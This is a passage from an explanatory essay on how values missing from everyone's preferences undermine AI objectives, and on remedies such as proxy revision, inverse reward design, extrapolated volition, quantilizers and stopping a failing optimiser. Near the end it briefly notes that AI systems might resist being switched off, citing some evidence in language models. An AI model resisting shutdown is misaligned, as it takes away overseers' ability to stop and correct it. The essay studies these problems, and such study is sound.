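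Those who think that value doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes find this hard to accept. Williams asks us to suppose that badly skewed experiences led some Nazis to believe sincerely that they were improving the human condition. Their sincerity might reduce the punishment they deserved, but their lives would still have been moral failures. If one of them then learned all the facts, reasoned consistently, and remained satisfied, that would seem to change nothing for the people he helped to kill. If value is independent of attitudes, we can simply say that he was missing something, and that a whole society of people like him would be missing it too.

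On this view, a shared omission could survive any amount of information and reflection. The worry about missing values is then most serious and hardest to check, because a society might have a terrible gap that none of its members could discover even in principle.

### Evolution as a common source of error

If moral facts are independent of us, we need a reason to think that our values track them. Evolutionary debunking arguments are meant to take that reason away. Dale and Saad illustrate them with an example. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still be true (one species does grow there), but you no longer have grounds for holding it. According to these arguments, natural selection is like the pill. It favored values that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and would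 have done so whether or not those values were correct.

If that is right, evolution biases everyone's values, as misleading evidence biases a whole jury. Averaging across cultures can correct a bias that only some cultures have, as when a planner from a monotonous town tells the others about variety, but if evolution gave everyone the bias, no human can supply the missing perspective.

Some of these arguments are global, meaning they apply to all our moral values at once. According to the most ambitious version, our values are wrong in ways we can't correct, because any standard we used to correct them would be just as suspect. Dale and Saad consider the global arguments the least plausible, because when an argument would overturn so much of what we believe, we may have more reason to doubt the argument than the beliefs. Critics also object that the same reasoning would discredit many beliefs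 besides moral ones.

Local arguments concern particular values. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines our reasons for being selfish but not our reasons for caring about everyone impartially. François Jaquet makes a similar case against favouring our own species. If either argument is right, people in every culture share the error of giving too much weight to themselves or to humans. These arguments don't show how large the error is. Dale and Saad distinguish mistakes of immense moral significance from the milder possibility that our values are not exactly right but lead to tolerable results.

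An argument that removes the support for a value doesn't establish the right weight, let alone identify a component that everyone has missed. There is also reason to doubt that evolution fixes people's weights very firmly. Aristotle and the critics of slavery he answered had the same evolved brains but disagreed about slavery. People who campaign for laboratory mice also have the same evolved brains as people who have never thought about them.

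Dale and Saad argue that treating moral facts as dependent on our attitudes doesn't fully escape these arguments. Suppose a person believes that wasting food is always wrong, and that moral facts are whatever people would endorse with full information. If this person would give up the belief about food after learning how evolution produced it, then by their own standard that belief is false. The evolutionary facts count against it even if there is no independent moral truth.

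Dale and Saad also apply the reasoning to digital minds. People might turn out to be biased against such minds and therefore leave those minds' preferences out when combining everyone's values. If the bias exists only because of the kinds of cooperation open to our ancestors, and doesn't track any real inferiority of digital minds, it doesn't justify leaving them out. That wouldn't show that any particular system can be harmed. Dreksler and colleagues' respondents mostly doubted that present systems have experiences, and that doubt has to be answered separately.

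## Proposed remedies and the evidence for each

If evolution or a shared upbringing has left the same gap in everyone's values, no way of combining those values can fill it. A remedy can bring in information from elsewhere by finding people who differ, watching what the optimiser does, reading stated goals more sceptically, or working out what people would think after reflection. Or it can leave the gap and limit the damage by optimising less hard or stopping early.

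### Adding inputs chosen because they differ

The five planners could recruit a sixth who grew up in a monotonous town and gives comfort, freedom and variety a weight of 1 each. This would raise the average weight on variety from 0 to one sixth, which is enough to settle the choice between two plans that differ only in variety. But plan C would still beat plan A. For plan A to win, that average must exceed two thirds, so the five would have to recruit eleven such people.

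Adding one designer can help much more when the optimiser can make gradual trade-offs. In the recommender example, three designers who all ignored well-being reached a true value of 17.3 out of 20. If a fourth joins who cares only about well-being, the optimum of the new average has a true value of 19.4. Well-being still has only half the weight of each other component, but the optimiser gives up very little of the others to gain the first few units of it.

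A newcomer can also differ in ways that don't help. A planner who weights comfort at 1.9 and freedom at 0.1 makes the group more diverse by Page's measure but adds no weight on variety. Likewise, the reward models still shared habits despite their different pretraining. A single stronger judge helped Yue and Vance's models more than a vote of weaker ones did, but picking a judge for that reason requires knowing what the others are getting wrong.

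A group that doesn't know what it is missing can still choose whom to consult by their circumstances, starting with the people the decision will affect. The siblings can ask their mother about her days without first guessing that mornings matter. This works only for values that somebody already holds. It also does little for a new kind of being, since nobody will think of consulting it until they suspect that it has interests.

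### Revising the proxy as its effects appear

Designers can also change the proxy while the optimiser is running. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell work out when this is sure to help, using a quantity they call sensitivity. With u for true value and c for the resources a state uses, the sensitivity of component i is

(∂u/∂sᵢ) / (∂c/∂sᵢ).

This is roughly how much true value would rise if that component received slightly more resources. In the recommender example it equals 1/(2sᵢ), so true value is always most sensitive to the scarcest component.

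At each stage, the designers give the system a proxy with only the most and the least sensitive components, and the system holds everything else fixed. Suppose the recommender starts with 2 for revenue, 4 for engagement and 6 each for diversity and well-being, for a true value of 18. Revenue is the most sensitive component and well-being ties for the least, so they form the first proxy. Optimising it brings both to 4.9 and raises true value to 19.8. A second proxy of engagement and diversity brings true value to just under 20, and two more stages reach the best state, with 5 of everything. No proxy lowers true value, even though each omits half of the components.

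Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the procedure reaches the best state whenever Compactness holds and, roughly, no component has increasing returns. They also give a weaker result for a system that can't hold the other components fixed. In that case, the proxy should contain only the most sensitive components, which at the recommender's starting point are revenue and engagement. Optimising them is guaranteed to raise true value at first if the system changes the world slowly relative to how quickly people react.

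That guarantee also assumes an efficient system, one that lowers an omitted component only when doing so frees resources for the proxy. An inefficient system might destroy most of the diversity for a negligible gain in revenue. If the designers can't rule this out, the safest choice is to switch the system off immediately, though this yields no benefit.

Neth objects that people use proxies because they lack the measurements this procedure requires. The designers have to measure every component, because any of them may belong in the next proxy, and they have to know how much each one adds to true value. The convergence proof also depends on Compactness, a condition Neth considers too strong. Neth still accepts that changing the proxy over time can sometimes prevent failure.

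A shared omission makes the objection stronger, since designers who have never thought of well-being can't estimate its sensitivity. Suppose they run the procedure with the three components they know about. If the system holds well-being at 6, the other three components end at 4.6 each and true value reaches 19.9. If the system is free to change well-being, it falls to zero and true value ends at 17.3. Most of the protection therefore comes from holding well-being fixed, which would work even if nobody knew that well-being mattered.

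Researchers working on impact minimisation try to keep things fixed without knowing what they are, by restricting changes to the world as a whole. This is hard, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect it to remain so. A system allowed to change almost nothing can't do much good, and holding everything fixed also preserves any great wrong that nobody has noticed.

### Treating a stated goal as evidence

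Averaging value functions means taking each one literally, so a component missing from all of them gets no weight. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Inverse Reward Design* that a robot should instead treat its stated goal as evidence about what the designer wanted, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

In their example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot to reach a target quickly. She expects it to meet lawns and dirt paths, so she writes a reward function that favours dirt over grass. The robot then comes across lava. Alice's function doesn't penalise lava, so a robot that followed it literally might drive straight in. But Alice tested her function only in places without lava, where penalising lava would not have changed the robot's behaviour, so we can't infer from her choice how she feels about lava.

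The method makes this precise by assuming that designers tend to choose functions that work well where they test them. The probability that Alice writes a particular function, given what she truly wants, is proportional to

exp(β × the true value of the behaviour that the function produces in testing),

where β measures how good she is at designing reward functions. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward function, given the one she wrote. Functions that differ only in their weight on lava remain as likely, relative to one another, as they were before.

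Being uncertain won't protect the robot unless it is also cautious. Suppose it considers weights of −10, 0 and 10 on lava equally likely, and can either cross one square of lava or take a detour over four squares of grass, each with a weight of −1. The average weight on lava is zero, so a robot that maximises its average score crosses the lava. A robot that maximises its worst-case score compares −10 with −4 and takes the detour. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), which refines the method, describes several ways of being cautious. The robot can maximise the worst-case reward for each state or for a whole route, or it can compare each state with some familiar baseline.

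Treating the functions as evidence differs from averaging them most clearly when there are many designers. If a hundred engineers all write functions for lawns and dirt paths, each function gives lava a weight of zero, and so does their average. A robot that treats the functions as evidence becomes more certain about grass but stays as unsure about lava as before, so it can respond sensibly to a gap that all the functions share.

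Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in small simulated grids called Lavaland. In two versions, the robot had a separate indicator for each kind of terrain, including lava. In two harder versions, Alice had built no indicator for lava, so the robot had to work from raw observations, in which lava looked different from grass and dirt. The researchers report that the cautious robot avoided the lava and did substantially better than one that took the reward function literally. On another map, one sensor classified some squares as grass while another classified them as the target. The cautious robot went to a square that both sensors classified as the target.

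The robot succeeded in those toy worlds because something looked unfamiliar. If lava had looked exactly like dirt to every sensor, the robot would have had no reason to hesitate. This method might detect the kind of novelty the ventilator introduced, when a heartbeat no longer meant a working brain. A machine reasoning this way could have noticed that the old rule for declaring death no longer settled the matter, but somebody would still have had to tell it whether such patients should count as alive.

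The method can make things worse when the neglected thing was already present during testing. Suppose Alice's test lawns were full of hedgehogs, and she gave them no weight because she never thought about them. The robot assumes that her function works well on those lawns, so it concludes that she doesn't mind if it runs hedgehogs over. Similarly, a machine that learned from the stated goals of Athenian citizens would have taken their silence about slaves' freedom as evidence that it didn't matter.

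A shared omission can also reappear in the list of reward functions that the robot considers. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) requires only that the robot can start with a probability for each possible true function and update it on evidence. But if every function that penalises lava starts with a probability of zero, no evidence will raise those probabilities. A cautious robot that avoids whatever it hasn't seen before will also avoid new things that Alice would have loved.

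### Extrapolating what people would value

Some values are missing from what people say they want but would appear if they knew more or thought longer. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would grant his request without helping him. The paper applies the same idea to humanity, proposing that an AI system work out what people would want if they knew more, thought more clearly and were more like the people they wish they were, and then act where those wishes agree.

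Yudkowsky prefers extrapolation to any list of principles because he thinks human psychology contains hundreds of separate drives. Even if programmers could transfer the first ten perfectly, he asks what would happen to the eleventh through the 245th. Extrapolation starts from people's minds, so it could find a value that nobody had thought to write down. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, similarly describes the philosopher William Frankena's list of intrinsic goods as certainly incomplete, though it has more than 25 entries, including life and consciousness.

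Arbital describes three ways of extrapolating, which suit different kinds of omission. With more factual knowledge, Jefferson would have known that species can die out. With better self-knowledge, the siblings might realise how much they value getting up when they like. After hearing more moral arguments, people could change their minds about things that now seem normal, and one of Yudkowsky's candidates is keeping chimpanzees in cages.

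This remedy depends on what people are already disposed to value. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if only 20% of humanity were kind, or would become kind on reflection. The other 80% might agree to a rule that lets people do anything with their own computers, including creating minds and torturing them. Nobody who agreed to the rule would suffer from it, and the new minds would have no say. He calls this a real possibility. He still refuses to adjust the procedure to prevent it, because an adjustment might introduce new errors. He would, however, let the programmers switch it off entirely.

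A kind minority might still have enough influence if the strength of people's wishes counts. Arbital refers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament in which each member has limited influence and can use most of it on one issue. Few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world with superintelligent machines, so a small group that cared strongly could protect them. This would help when averaging dilutes a rare value.

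The parliament would also help cruel minorities. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts an objection by Thomas Cederborg to a version in which a randomly chosen member becomes dictator if negotiations fail. Suppose 1% of members want to create a hell for everybody else, and the others value the future they want at 1 and that hell at −100. If talks fail, the others face a 99% chance of the first and a 1% chance of the second, which is worse on average than getting nothing. They would give up almost anything to avoid that gamble, so the 1% could demand control of the whole future.

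Nobody can yet carry out the extrapolation, so it is supported only by argument. Arbital describes it as far too difficult a goal for the first powerful AI system, partly because even an instruction like "know more" is complicated and involves value judgments.

The result of extrapolation would also be hard to check. Yudkowsky considers appointing a judge who could veto the outcome if it seems terrible, but he points out that even most abolitionists of 1800 would have been disgusted to see interracial marriages in the America of 2000. If extrapolation did supply a value that everyone now lacks, its results would probably look strange or wrong to anyone alive today, and the judge might veto the correction that made extrapolation worthwhile.

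### Choosing at random from the better options

A quantilizer limits the damage from a missing value without anyone having to identify it. Jessica Taylor proposed it while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives her example of a system tasked with making money on the stock market that gives no weight to whether it causes a crash.

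The designers begin with a set of actions they trust and a probability for each. In the stock market example, these could be the trades a sensible human might make and how often they would make each one. The quantilizer ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to its original probability.

An action with an original probability of p now has a probability of p/q if it is in the top fraction, and zero otherwise. No action has therefore become more than 1/q times as likely. Let h(a) be the harm that action a does, which is never negative. Then

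expected harm = Σ (p(a)/q) h(a), summed over the top fraction, ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(a) h(a), summed over the whole trusted set.

If an action from the trusted set does 0.001 units of harm on average, and q is 0.01, a quantilized action does at most 0.1 units of harm on average.

The proof doesn't depend on the kind of harm, so the bound holds for a market crash, a loss of variety, or damage to something nobody has thought of valuing. It also holds if every input to the score omits the same thing, because the score only determines which trusted actions remain eligible.

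The method's weak point is the trusted set. If its average harm were 0.02, the bound would be 2, which is uninformative if the worst possible harm is 1. Nobody can estimate the average harm to a component they haven't thought of. People may reasonably believe that ordinary human actions rarely cause new kinds of disaster, but ordinary actions can do great harm that everyone ignores. For example, a quantilizer trained on the conduct of Athenian citizens would have kept slaves. The method is therefore best at preventing harms that only an optimiser would cause.

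The protection weakens when a quantilizer chooses each action in a long series separately. Suppose a disaster requires three actions in a row, each with a probability of 0.001 in the trusted set. A trusted person would take all three once in a billion attempts. A quantilizer that chooses each action separately, with q at 0.01, could do so once in a thousand. If it chose a whole three-step plan instead, the probability would rise by a factor of at most 100 rather than a million.

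The table shows what the agent gives up for safety in the junction with twenty switches, where it misjudges only the setting that makes the trains crash, which it scores highest. The figures hold if the trusted set contains every setting with equal probability and the agent's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| Fraction q | Chance of a crash | Average score of the chosen setting |
|---|---|---|
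| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 500,000 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.995 |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 100 | 0.99995 |

Reducing q from 0.01 to 0.0001 makes a crash a hundred times as likely and raises the score by only half a percent. By keeping q at 0.01, the designers get nearly all the benefit of optimisation with little of the danger. They would lose far more of the benefit if excellent options were rare. If only one setting in a million were good, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 would find it about once in 10,000 tries. A quantilizer therefore suits tasks that a person could sometimes do well by luck, and it would be a poor way to search for a discovery that nobody would make by chance.

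A quantilizer with a fixed q and trusted set never concentrates all its choices on the highest-scoring states, however much computing power it has, so the theorems that led Cross and colleagues to favour designs of this kind don't apply to it. Their recommendation is based on how other optimisers fail, and doesn't show how well a quantilizer would do a real job.

### Stopping when things get worse

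Neth suggests building the best proxy available, optimizing for it, and stopping if things get worse, an approach he calls chill optimization. The designers can then look for a better proxy and try again. They don't need to measure every component or even say how good the world is, as long as they can tell whether it is improving. Karwowski and colleagues suggest a similar early-stopping rule for systems that learn from rewards.

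The strategy doesn't guarantee any improvement, because true value may fall from the start. Its success also depends on what observers can notice. Suppose the recommender optimises revenue and engagement, and diversity and well-being decline together. An observer sensitive to all four components would stop the system at 5 of each, where true value is 20. An observer who overlooks well-being would notice the loss of diversity, but later, and would stop the system when true value had fallen to 19. An observer who overlooks both would let true value fall to 14.1.

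Suppose the recommender starts from the state worth 18 and optimises the average of the three proxies that omit well-being. The observer who overlooks well-being would see the total of the other three components rise from 12 to 17.3 and would have no reason to intervene, although true value would end below 18.

A person who notices a decline may not know what caused it. Neth points out that true value might fall because of a natural disaster or a hostile group while the optimiser is doing good, and stopping the optimiser would then make things worse. Even when the cause is clear, officials may have legal or institutional reasons to continue a failing policy.

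An AI system might also resist being switched off. Neth mentions some evidence of such resistance in current language models, but says it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He still thinks building a system that lets people stop it is probably easier than finding the right proxy for every situation.

Some effects appear only after a delay. If residents take five years to get bored with a new town, and a developer can build a thousand towns in two years, the complaints will arrive after the last town is finished. Even if every resident could say exactly what was wrong, stopping in response to complaints would help only if the developer built more slowly.
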